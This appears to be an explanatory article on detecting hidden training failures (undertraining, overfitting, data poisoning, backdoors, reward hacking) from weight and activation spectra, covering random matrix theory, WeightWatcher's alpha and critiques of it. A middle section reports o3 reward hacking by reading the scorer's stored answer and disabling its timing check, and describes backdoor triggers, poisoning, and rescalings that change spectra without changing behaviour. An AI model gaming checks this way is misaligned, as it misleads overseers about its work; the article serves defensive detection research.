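# Detecting hidden training failures from the spectra of a network's weights and activations

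## What a spectrum is, and the failures it might reveal

A trained neural network is a file of numbers, and anyone can download thousands of such files for free. The maker usually includes a short description, called a model card, but keeps the training data, the test results and the history of the training run. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, ask whether someone who has only the numbers could tell a soundly trained model from one that has memorised its training data. That person might also worry that the model learned too little or learned to score well in training by cheating, or that someone tampered with its training data or planted a hidden behaviour in the model.

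Running the model on test questions catches some of these faults, but it works badly when the tester does not know what to ask, as with a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of faults in the model's weights and activations. Much of that work relies on the spectrum of a matrix, a list of values showing how strongly the matrix acts in each of its directions.

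### Weights, activations and their spectra

Most of a network's parameters are in weight matrices. A layer multiplies its input vector by its weight matrix and passes the result on, usually after another simple operation. The vectors passed between layers are the network's activations. Anyone with the network's file can study the weights directly, because they are the same for every input, but observing activations requires running the network on an input.

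Any weight matrix $W$ factors as $W = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions, and $S$ holds one non-negative number, called a singular value, for each matched pair. Each singular value is the factor by which $W$ stretches an input along the matching input direction. A 4-by-4 matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 quadruples the length of inputs along one direction, doubles it along another and leaves it unchanged along the remaining two.

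The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. Random matrix theory is mostly about eigenvalues, so for a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, analysts usually compute $X = \frac{1}{N}W^\top W$ and plot a histogram of its eigenvalues, called the layer's empirical spectral density.

The spectrum of a layer's activations is the set of eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. To compute this matrix, the analyst runs many inputs through the model, records the vector that enters the layer each time, subtracts the average vector, and then averages the product of every pair of coordinates over all inputs. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one direction. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, did this for three language models with ordinary text from WikiText and BookCorpus. The text needed no labels because the calculation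 doesn't depend on whether the model's output is right.

### Effective rank

It is often useful to boil a spectrum down to one number: how many directions does this matrix really use? The ordinary rank, which counts the singular values above zero, is little help with a trained network, where noise keeps nearly all of them above zero. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a softer count. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that add up to 1. Then take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

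$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their contributions to the entropy are 0.347, 0.347, 0.260 and 0.260, which sum to 1.213, and the exponential of 1.213 is about 3.4. So the matrix has rank 4 but uses about 3.4 directions. The result would be 4 if all four shares were equal, and 1 if one singular value had the entire share. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change the result, which makes it easier to compare layers whose weights differ in overall size.

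A reported effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed from singular values or from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. Roy and Vetterli use shares of the singular values, but the same calculation also works on the eigenvalues, which are squares. For the example above, the list becomes 16, 4, 1 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 3.4 to about 2.3.

### What pure noise looks like

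Suppose the largest eigenvalue of some layer is 3. Is that large? The usual yardstick is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the eigenvalue histogram of a big matrix with independent random entries. Let the entries have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $Q = N/M$ be the number of rows per column, with $Q$ at least 1. As the matrix grows with $Q$ held fixed, the histogram of $X$ settles onto the density

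$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2$$

between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and onto zero outside them. The stretch between the edges is the bulk.

With variance 1 and four times as many rows as columns, $1/\sqrt{Q}$ is 0.5 and the edges are $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Every direction has a true variance of 1, but the largest eigenvalue is nine times the smallest, only because the number of rows is finite. The bulk narrows with more rows per column, and at $Q = 100$ it runs from 0.81 to 1.21. A square matrix has the widest bulk, from 0 to 4.

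For pure noise, the top eigenvalue converges to the upper edge as the matrix grows. In a finite matrix it fluctuates around the edge by an amount that shrinks as $N^{-2/3}$, so analysts allow a small margin. An eigenvalue beyond that margin, such as 3 in the example, is called a spectral outlier and indicates that the entries were not independent noise.

### When a planted signal shows

An outlier is evidence of structure, but a matrix can have structure without one. The standard way to study this is the spiked covariance model, which treats the rows of the matrix as samples from a population whose variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is $\ell$. The question is whether an observer who sees only the sample eigenvalues can detect the exceptional direction.

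Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, give a complete answer for the limit of large matrices. Write $c = 1/Q$ for the number of columns per row. If $\ell$ is greater than $1 + \sqrt{c}$, one sample eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at

$$\ell + \frac{c\,\ell}{\ell - 1}$$

If $\ell$ lies between 1 and $1 + \sqrt{c}$, the top sample eigenvalue goes to the upper edge of the bulk, as it would with no signal. The cut-off $1 + \sqrt{c}$ is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004) derived it for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, and Baik and Silverstein's result also covers real and non-Gaussian data.

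In the running example, $c$ is 0.25 and the threshold is 1.5. A population eigenvalue of 3 appears at $3 + 0.75/2 = 3.375$, well above the edge at 2.25. A population eigenvalue of 1.4 stays hidden, although the data vary 40% more in that direction than in any other. Sakuma and Valeau (2026) state in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* that below the threshold the top eigenvalue carries no information about the spike.

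The threshold is easily confused with the edge of the bulk. The threshold of 1.5 applies to the population eigenvalues, which nobody observes, while the edge of 2.25 applies to the sample eigenvalues. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) treats the two as equivalent at one point. The difference matters in practice because a population eigenvalue of 2 is below the edge but still produces a visible outlier at 2.5 in the sample.

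These results describe infinitely large matrices, but they are good approximations at ordinary sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated data with half as many columns as rows and planted eigenvalues of 3 and 4, for which the formula predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. They observed outliers at 3.78 and 4.59 with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and at 3.55 and 4.66 with 200 rows and 100 columns. They also planted an eigenvalue of 0.1, which appeared below the bulk at about the predicted 0.04, so directions with unusually low variance can also produce outliers.

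An analyst can lower the threshold for activations but not for weights. For activations, $c$ is the number of coordinates divided by the number of recorded vectors, so running more inputs shrinks it. The hidden eigenvalue of 1.4 would emerge from the bulk with more than 6.25 independent vectors per coordinate. Neighbouring words of one text are not independent, so the number of recorded vectors needed is higher. Sakuma and Valeau note that when $c$ goes to zero the threshold disappears and every spike becomes visible. The architecture fixes the shape of a weight matrix, so if a fault leaves only a faint mark on the weights, that mark will stay hidden in the bulk.

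### Trained weights against the random baseline

A freshly initialised network is random, and Staats and colleagues confirm that the spectra of its weight matrices match the Marchenko-Pastur law. Training then causes some matrices to deviate from it. In Pythia, an open language model whose makers saved snapshots throughout training, large outliers emerged in some attention matrices and grew more numerous in the later layers. To test whether these outliers were related to the data, Staats and colleagues compared the singular directions of each weight matrix with the main directions of the activations entering the same layer. They found strong overlap where the spectrum deviated from the random baseline and little inside the bulk. Some of the overlap was among unusually small singular values, which an analyst who looks only at the largest ones would miss.

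*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea by removing singular values from attention matrices. In the language model Mistral-7B, setting every value above the estimated noise edge to zero lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, from 0.814 to 0.256, where guessing gives 0.25. The bulk also contained more than noise, since removing an equal number of below-edge values from LLaMA-2-7B lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.458 to 0.329. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing some 7,000 below-edge values from one type of attention matrix lowered the MMLU score to chance.

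The outlier counts may be unreliable. The 112,458 values that Dewage and colleagues removed from Mistral-7B are about a third of all the singular values in its attention matrices, but the theory of spikes assumes only a handful. They also report around 1,490 outliers per layer for the attention-output matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, while Staats and colleagues found no significant outliers in the attention-output matrix of the layer they plot from the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The most likely reason is that the two groups estimate the noise level differently. Staats and colleagues use the variance of the whole matrix and Dewage and colleagues use the median squared singular value, and the position of the edge depends directly on that choice. The law is in any case only an approximation for trained weights, whose spectra tend to have power-law tails even though the individual entries do not, as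 Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) point out in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*.

Healthy models have many outliers in the spectra of their trained weight matrices and stop working without them, so an outlier alone does not indicate a fault. A useful test has to detect a more specific feature of the spectrum that is present when there is a fault and absent otherwise.

### Five failures

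Undertraining means that a model, or a layer of it, has learned less than its data and size allow. About 50,000 steps into a 143,000-step Pythia run, for example, one of the later layers still lacked the strong outliers it would have by the end. Anyone who received that snapshot as a finished model would have an undertrained one. Undertraining can also be limited to some layers, which stay nearly idle while others are well trained. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), idle layers are hard to identify from activations alone, because a layer that seems to change very little may be underused or may be highly structured along a few dominant directions. The paper therefore turns to the weight spectrum.

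A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Prakash and Martin trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 100 of each digit, for up to ten million steps. It fitted the training images early but became good at unseen images only after about a million steps. With further training, its accuracy on unseen images fell substantially, and nobody could have detected this from its accuracy on the training images, which stayed essentially perfect.

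In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns. For example, if an email company trains its spam filter on users' reports, a spammer with enough accounts can mark thousands of his own advertisements as legitimate, and the next version of the filter will let them through. If the planted examples share a feature that ordinary messages lack, they can show up as an outlier in the covariance of the activations.

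A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier might read every ordinary sign correctly but report a stop sign as a speed limit whenever it has a small yellow square stuck to it. Poisoning is a common way to install a backdoor, but poisoning can also work without a trigger, as in the spammer's case, and an attacker who controls the weights can build in a backdoor without changing the training data. Ordinary testing misses the behaviour because ordinary test images have no yellow squares. Much of the appeal of spectral methods is that the tester does not have to guess the trigger.

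Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, where a model tries different actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, defines it as earning high reward without completing the intended task. In one case from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast numerical code. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism that would have measured its true running time. Gui found similar behaviour in more recent coding models. He gave them hard problems in an environment from which he had removed every copy of the answer, and nearly all of them searched for it anyway.

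METR notes that a model receives no reward during an evaluation, so cheating there is evidence of a tendency it picked up in training. A test of the weights would have to find that tendency, which may not have a distinctive spectral shape. A backdoor links one trigger to one response, and such a narrow link could plausibly occupy a few directions in a matrix. Cheating on a coding task, by contrast, draws on the same skills as honest programming, such as reading files and tracing how a program runs.

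### What a test may require

Two equally accurate detectors can differ greatly in usefulness, depending on what the person running them must already have. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Needed besides the suspect's weights | What it makes possible | Must the model run? | Label-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Comparing the spectrum of each weight matrix with a random baseline | No | Yes |
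| A trusted base model | Subtracting the base's weights and studying the spectrum of the difference | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled inputs | Computing the covariance spectrum and effective rank of the activations | Yes | Yes |
| Clean comparison models | Checking whether the suspect's statistics fall outside the normal range | Depends on the statistic | Yes, if someone supplies the models ready-made |
| A labelled set of bad models | Training a classifier to separate good models from bad | Depends on the statistic | No |

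A test is label-free here if it needs neither task labels nor examples of models or data already known to be bad. Only requiring the labelled set of bad models clearly disqualifies a test. Clean comparison models are a borderline case, because a tester who has to train them will usually need labelled data for the task, and the test is then not label-free in practice.

Label-free methods also rely on assumptions. Somebody has to vouch for the trusted base and the clean models, and any fault already in the base disappears when the tester subtracts it. A base is often easy to find, since a large share of public models are fine-tuned versions of a few well-known ones. Some makers distribute only a LoRA adapter, a small file of low-rank weight changes for a larger model, so the tester has the difference without subtracting anything.

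A statistic may be computed from the suspect model's weights alone, but someone must still choose the threshold above which it indicates a failure. The Marchenko-Pastur law provides such a threshold from theory. Most other statistics lack one, so researchers usually set it by examining models they believe to be sound. Tests based on these statistics therefore need clean comparison models as well as the suspect model's weights.

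## How the tail of a weight spectrum is measured and explained

The tail exponent, alpha, is the best-known statistic that can be computed from the suspect model's weights alone. It measures how quickly the histogram of a layer's eigenvalues thins out at the large end. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) found slowly thinning, or heavy, tails in nearly every large trained network they examined, and argued that training itself produces them. The open-source program WeightWatcher computes alpha for each layer of a model.

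### Fitting alpha

In a power-law tail, the density of eigenvalues is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, because each doubling of $\lambda$ divides the density by $2^\alpha$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 2 and 64 when $\alpha$ is 6.

Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, describe the procedure. WeightWatcher starts with the eigenvalues of $X = \frac{1}{N}W^\top W$ (the covariance of a layer's weights, except that nobody subtracts the mean). It then picks a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$ and ignores everything below it, because only the upper end of the spectrum is supposed to follow a power law. To the $n$ eigenvalues at or above the cutoff, it fits alpha by maximum likelihood:

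$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

The cutoff eigenvalue counts towards $n$, although its own logarithm is zero.

Suppose the large eigenvalues of a layer are 1, 2, 4 and 8. With the cutoff at 1, the logarithms of the eigenvalues divided by the cutoff are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which add up to 4.16, so alpha is $1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96$. With the cutoff at 2, three eigenvalues remain and the logarithms add up to 2.08, so alpha is $1 + 3/2.08 = 2.44$. Dropping the smallest eigenvalue raises alpha by almost 0.5.

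The program tries many cutoffs and measures each fit by its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. It keeps the cutoff with the smallest distance. In the example, the distance is 0.25 with the cutoff at 1 and 0.33 with the cutoff at 2, so of these two the program would choose 1 and report 1.96. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer from the image classifier VGG19 in which two cutoffs fit almost equally well, and they say such cases are not uncommon.

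*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Hill estimator, for which the analyst sets the number of tail eigenvalues. Its version of the formula leaves the cutoff eigenvalue out of the count and gives 1.72 and 1.96 on the same four eigenvalues. The difference in counting disappears in a long tail, but the difference in how the cutoff is chosen remains, so alphas from two papers may not be comparable.

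### Alpha-hat

Alpha depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues, so it describes the shape of the tail and says nothing about the size of the matrix. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, put the size back in with a second statistic, alpha-hat. For one layer it is alpha times the base-10 logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, and for a model with $L$ layers it is the average:

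$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \log_{10} \lambda_{\max,l}$$

The layer in the example has an alpha-hat of $1.96 \times 0.903 = 1.77$, or 2.21 with the higher cutoff.

The argument for multiplying $\alpha$ by $\log \lambda_{\max}$ builds on an older theory, which measures a network's complexity by multiplying the sizes (norms) of its weight matrices and predicts that less complex networks perform better on new data. Alpha seems to conflict with this prediction, because a heavier tail usually comes with a larger norm. Martin and Mahoney propose that $\alpha \log \lambda_{\max}$ is roughly the logarithm of the sum of the squared weights, which would make alpha-hat a refinement of the older measure. They derive the relation only for square random matrices with an alpha close to 1, and rely on simulations and real networks for other values of alpha.

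Unlike alpha, alpha-hat depends on how the analyst scales the matrix. Leaving out the factor $1/N$ for a layer with 4,096 rows adds 3.6 to the logarithm, which adds nearly 11 to alpha-hat if alpha is 3.

### The phases of training

Martin and Mahoney also sorted spectra by eye into "5+1 phases" of training. They model each weight matrix as random noise plus a learned signal, and in this model the signal grows across the first five phases.

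| Phase | What the eigenvalue histogram looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits all of it |
| Bleeding-out | A small shelf of eigenvalues sits just above the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | A clean bulk, with a few outliers well beyond it |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and the bulk runs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | No bulk fits, and a power law describes the spectrum better |
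| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues are at zero |

The "+1" is rank-collapse, a degenerate state that the theory predicts. The two researchers could produce it only by penalising large weights extremely heavily.

A finished model can be in any of the phases, even though their order resembles a timeline. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* places LeNet5, a digit reader from the 1990s, in the bulk+spikes phase. The law fits the bulk of one of its layers up to an eigenvalue of about 3.5, and the outliers run from about 5 to 25. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has heavy tails, with alphas of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 in its three dense layers. Martin and Mahoney also moved a small version of AlexNet through the phases by changing only the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each update. As they cut it from 500 to 2, the spectra went from random-like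 to heavy-tailed and accuracy on new images rose.

That experiment is the best evidence that the phases reflect something real, but the boundaries between them are less certain. One layer of the small AlexNet has 9 or 18 spikes, depending on where the analyst draws the edge of the bulk, and half of the 18 could count as bleeding-out. A network can also train well without a heavy tail. The retrained LeNet5 that Martin and Mahoney examined had none and classified 99.25% of its test digits correctly.

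### What the values are supposed to mean

The usual interpretation of alpha comes from experience with well-regarded public models. According to Martin and Hinrichs, 80 to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have an alpha between 2 and 6. Within that range, they consider smaller values better and 2 ideal. They consider a layer undertrained if its alpha is above 6 and probably overfitted if it is below 2. When they compared two language models, all the layers of Falcon-40b fell between 2 and 6, while Llama-65b had many above 6 and a few below 2. They suggest that the layers below 2 were compensating for layers that contributed little. To test this, they reduced the trainable part of a small network, and the layer that had to compensate developed a tail with an alpha below 2.

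Many layers in well-regarded networks break the rules. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, three versions of the VGG classifier each have a layer with an exponent of 1.95 to 1.98. Inception, another leading classifier of its day, has layers at 4.48 and 5.26, and Martin and Mahoney suggest that it may not be fully optimised. They could be right, but a rule is hard to refute when its exceptions are explained away like this.

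A low alpha is also ambiguous. Martin and Hinrichs warn that mislabelled training data can make it spuriously small, as can too high a learning rate or too small a batch, which may leave a few abnormally large eigenvalues unrelated to useful learning. A layer with an alpha of 2.1 may therefore be excellent, or it may be damaged, with an alpha that is falling from 4. Alpha can't distinguish these cases, though shuffling the weights sometimes can.

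### The analogy with physics

The original explanation for why training produces a heavy tail was an analogy with statistical mechanics. Physicists find heavy-tailed spectra in disordered systems whose parts are strongly correlated, and they often model such a system with a random matrix whose entries are independent but vary widely in size. Martin and Mahoney model a trained matrix the same way, as if each weight $w$ were drawn from a distribution whose density falls off as $|w|^{-(1+\mu)}$.

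For an infinitely large matrix of this kind, alpha is $1 + \mu/2$. The thresholds for alpha come from random matrix theory, which puts boundaries between different kinds of behaviour at $\mu = 2$ and $\mu = 4$. The lower boundary translates directly to an alpha of 2. For a density $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, the mean eigenvalue diverges at an alpha of 2 and the variance is already infinite at 3, although Martin and Hinrichs say the variance becomes infinite below 2. The mean eigenvalue equals the average squared weight, so an alpha below 2, taken literally, describes a matrix whose weights have infinite variance. The weights of a real matrix always have finite variance, so a trained layer with an alpha of 1.95 has not crossed a physical boundary.

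The upper threshold is less well supported. With $\mu = 4$, the formula gives an alpha of 3, not 6. The threshold of 6 comes from fits to simulated matrices of ordinary size, where the estimates run high and depend on the matrix's shape. Martin and Hinrichs call values above 6 uninformative because so little tail is left to measure. An alpha of 8 therefore means that the program found no heavy tail. The network may be undertrained, or it may be a network like LeNet5.

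The analogy assumes that a matrix full of correlations has the same spectrum as an uncorrelated one with extreme entries. Martin and Mahoney acknowledge that trained weights do not have such entries, and say they cannot tell which physical mechanism, if any, is at work. They use the analogy to classify spectra, and it doesn't imply that a heavier tail makes a better model.

### SETOL

SETOL (semi-empirical theory of learning) is an attempt to supply that missing link. It adapts a model from the physics of learning in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is hypothetical in the classic version, but Martin and Hinrichs use the trained layer itself as the teacher, $T$, and consider all possible student matrices $S$ with a similar spectrum. They define the layer's quality through the average overlap between student and teacher, where the overlap is the sum of the squared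 entries of $\frac{1}{N}S^\top T$. The reasoning seems to be that what the layer has learned is robust if matrices resembling the layer overlap strongly with it.

For very large matrices, the average becomes a sum over the eigenvalues in the tail:

$$\bar{Q}^2 = \sum_{i} G(\lambda_i), \qquad G(\lambda) = \int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda} R(z)\,dz$$

Here $R$ is the R-transform, a function that encodes the shape of the layer's spectrum. With a suitable choice of $R$ and some further approximations, the theory yields alpha and alpha-hat as measures of quality.

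The assumptions are strong. Each layer must contribute to accuracy independently. The averaging uses two approximations from physics that hold when learning is very noisy. Everything that helps on new data must lie in the tail, which is hard to reconcile with Dewage and colleagues' finding that removing singular values from the bulk makes language models less accurate. The eigenvalues in the tail must also multiply to 1.

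The last assumption can also be used as a test, by multiplying the eigenvalues and checking whether the product is 1. In the example the product is 64, so the layer fails, but dividing every eigenvalue by 2.83 would make it pass. The result is therefore meaningful only if the analyst has first fixed the scale of the matrix. Martin and Hinrichs report that the condition holds best when alpha is at or just above 2, both in a three-layer network and in public models such as Llama and Falcon. This agreement between two independent criteria is some evidence for the theory. However, they also report that the condition often holds fairly well when alpha is below 2, so it does little to distinguish ideal layers from overfitted ones. SETOL also does not derive the finding that the best layers have an alpha of 2, which remains an observation. Martin and Hinrichs call the further claim that such layers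 make the best possible model a conjecture.

### The High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur model

Hodgkinson and colleagues treat training as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the random starting point, with a temperature that sets the balance. From this they derive an approximate probability distribution for a trained network's feature matrices, which record how the network represents its training examples.

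To get from there to a spectrum, they need to know how strongly the eigenvalues repel each other. In an ordinary random matrix, two eigenvalues almost never coincide. Hodgkinson and colleagues assume that the joint density of the $N$ eigenvalues has the form

$$q(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N) \propto \prod_{i} e^{-V(\lambda_i)} \prod_{i<j} |\lambda_i - \lambda_j|^{\kappa/N}$$

where $V$ depends on the training setup. The second product is zero whenever two eigenvalues are equal, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly it pushes them apart. A symmetric matrix with no special structure has $\kappa = N$, while a diagonal matrix, which is as rigid as a matrix can be, has $\kappa = 0$. If $\kappa$ grows without limit as the matrix grows, the result is the Marchenko-Pastur law. If it settles at a finite value, the result is the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which has no upper edge and a tail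 that gets heavier as $\kappa$ falls.

In this model, a heavy tail indicates structure in the matrix and arises without extreme individual weights, as in real networks. The model also allows for a tail inherited from the data, but Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that inheritance cannot fully explain the tail, because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents. With suitable values of $\kappa$, the model's curves resemble the spectra of a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes.

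The result for weight matrices is narrower than the one for features, because it covers only a final layer fitted by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. It also gives little support to the idea of a fixed alpha. In Hodgkinson and colleagues' formulas, the far end of the weight spectrum is proportional to $\lambda^{c-1}e^{-b\lambda}$, where $c$ and $b$ are positive constants. This curve gets steadily steeper on a log-log plot, so the fitted alpha rises as the cutoff moves up. Hodgkinson and colleagues call it premature to link their parameters precisely to performance on new data.

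### The shape of the matrix

Alpha also depends on the matrix's shape, regardless of training. The bulk of a pure-noise matrix's spectrum narrows as the number of rows per column grows. With 100 rows per column, the largest eigenvalue is at most 1.5 times the smallest, so every logarithm in the formula is below about 0.4 and alpha is above 3.4 whatever the cutoff. Training widens the spectrum, but a long, thin matrix starts with a narrower one and so tends to end with a higher alpha.

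Hu and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained to distinguish 100 categories. Its last layer has a 512 by 100 weight matrix, and the standard method can make that layer look undertrained when it is not. Their correction, FARMS, slides a window over each weight matrix to cut out overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns. It then pools the blocks' eigenvalues and fits alpha to the pool, so that every layer is measured at the same ratio.

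Hu and colleagues tested the correction mostly by applying it to tasks such as pruning, which deletes a share of a model's weights to make it smaller. Existing methods use alpha to decide how much to delete from each layer, so a better alpha should do less damage. When 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B were removed, using the corrected alpha lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 96.02 to 79.42. With 70% removed from LLaMA-13B by a cruder method, perplexity fell from 2,029 to 414, which is still far too high for a usable language model. These gains suggest that the shape bias is real and large enough to matter. They are weaker evidence that the corrected alpha correctly identifies undertrained layers, since pruning and diagnosis are different tasks. The correction also gives the analyst another setting to choose, the window size.

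### Is the tail a power law?

Fitting a power law to any list of positive numbers that are not all equal gives an alpha, even if the numbers don't follow a power law. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) checked eight layers from four image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19. For each layer, they fitted a power law, generated 2,500 artificial samples from the fit, and measured how often a sample deviated from a power law as much as the real eigenvalues did. They also tried a truncated power law, which eventually falls off exponentially. They rejected the pure power law for six of the eight layers.

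Martin and Hinrichs suggest that critics who found no power law had not estimated alpha and the cutoff together. This does not apply to Thamm and colleagues, who used the same fitting package and report a fitted cutoff for every layer. Their alphas for AlexNet, 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02, exactly match those Martin and Mahoney had published, though the two groups disagree about what alpha describes.

The sizes of the matrices strengthen the criticism. The two layers that passed have 300 and 1,000 eigenvalues, and all four layers with 4,096 failed. We would expect this pattern if the power law were only a rough approximation, because a slight misfit is hard to detect in a small sample. A few hundred eigenvalues, only some of them in the tail, are hardly enough to establish a power law. Even if one holds, the estimate of alpha is noisy. For $n$ independent draws, its standard error is about $(\alpha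 - 1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.4 for an alpha of 5 and a tail of 100. Eigenvalues are not independent, so this formula is only a guide.

A true power law would also give about the same alpha wherever the analyst put the cutoff. In the third dense layer of VGG19, Thamm and colleagues found an exponent equivalent to an alpha of about 2 among the moderately large eigenvalues and about 3 among the largest. Martin and Hinrichs found two cutoffs for the same layer that fit almost equally well. It may be simpler to say that the tail bends than to call one fit good and the other bad, as they do.

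Thamm and colleagues conclude that alpha is a heuristic for comparing spectra, which seems right. A heuristic can still be useful if it correlates with accuracy, but this conclusion weakens explanations that treat an alpha of exactly 2 as special.

### Same function, different spectrum

A more basic problem is that a network's behaviour does not determine its spectra. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. If its outgoing weights are then divided by $c$, the next layer receives the same input as before. The network still gives the same answer to every input, but both weight matrices have changed, and generally so have their spectra.

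Suppose a layer has four neurons, each connected only to its own input, with weights 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.83. The eigenvalues are the squares of these weights, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and with the cutoff at 1, alpha is 1.96. Multiplying the last neuron's weight by 10 raises its eigenvalue to 800 and lowers alpha to 1.46, which would count as overfitted. Rescaling the neurons instead so that the eigenvalues become 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33 raises alpha to 8.0, which would count as undertrained, even though all three networks compute the same function.

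Without activations between the layers, there is even more freedom to change the weights without changing the network's output. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) points out that if a network multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and then by $B$, one can replace them with $SA$ and $BS^{-1}$ for any invertible $S$ and keep the same product. The first matrix can then have a completely different spectrum. The value and output matrices in each attention head of a language model are such a pair, because there is nothing nonlinear between them.

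Alpha-hat is also vulnerable to a simpler change, multiplying one whole layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10. This leaves both layers' alphas unchanged, but it raises the first layer's alpha-hat by twice that layer's alpha and lowers the second's by twice the second's alpha. In a two-layer network with alphas of 2 and 4, the model's alpha-hat, averaged over the layers, falls by 2.

Alpha can carry information about honest models because ordinary training does not rescale neurons at random, but what it carries depends on the training recipe. Liu trained small networks on all their data at every step, which removed the noise from random batches. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, produced heavy tails, while plain gradient descent did not at any of the settings tested. The networks with the heaviest tails did not consistently have the lowest test error. An analyst can therefore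 learn little about a model from an alpha of 4 without knowing what the same architecture and optimiser normally produce.

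## How well weight spectra predict test accuracy

A spectral statistic that distinguishes accurate models from inaccurate ones is useful even if nobody can fully explain the heavy tails. Researchers have used such statistics to rank related models, to follow one model through training, and to judge a single finished model without comparing it to others. Most of the evidence is about ranking, but someone who downloads one model from a stranger needs to judge it on its own.

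### The survey of public models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) ran the first large test, published in *Nature Communications* as *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. They downloaded hundreds of public models, used WeightWatcher to compute statistics of the weight matrices, and compared those statistics with accuracies already reported by others. They used no training or test data.

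Martin, Peng and Mahoney's most detailed results cover families of image classifiers. They measured agreement between alpha-hat and accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two put every pair of models in the same order, -1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Alpha-hat should be lower in more accurate models, so the ideal tau is -1. Tau was -1 for five ResNets and for four DenseNets, -0.93 for six VGG models, and -0.89 for a separate set of 19 ResNets.

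These numbers are less impressive than they look. The average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which needs no power-law fit, had the same tau as the exponent in three of the four sets and a tau of -0.79 for the 19 ResNets, so the exponent added little. In each family the deepest model was the most accurate and the shallowest was the least accurate, so the number of layers would also have predicted accuracy well. With only four DenseNets, a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of matching their accuracy ranking perfectly.

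The survey's summary of its wider results covers 108 models with 17 architectures. It includes only architectures for which the statistics were positively correlated with test error, as the theory predicts, so readers can't tell from the summary how often the statistics fail.

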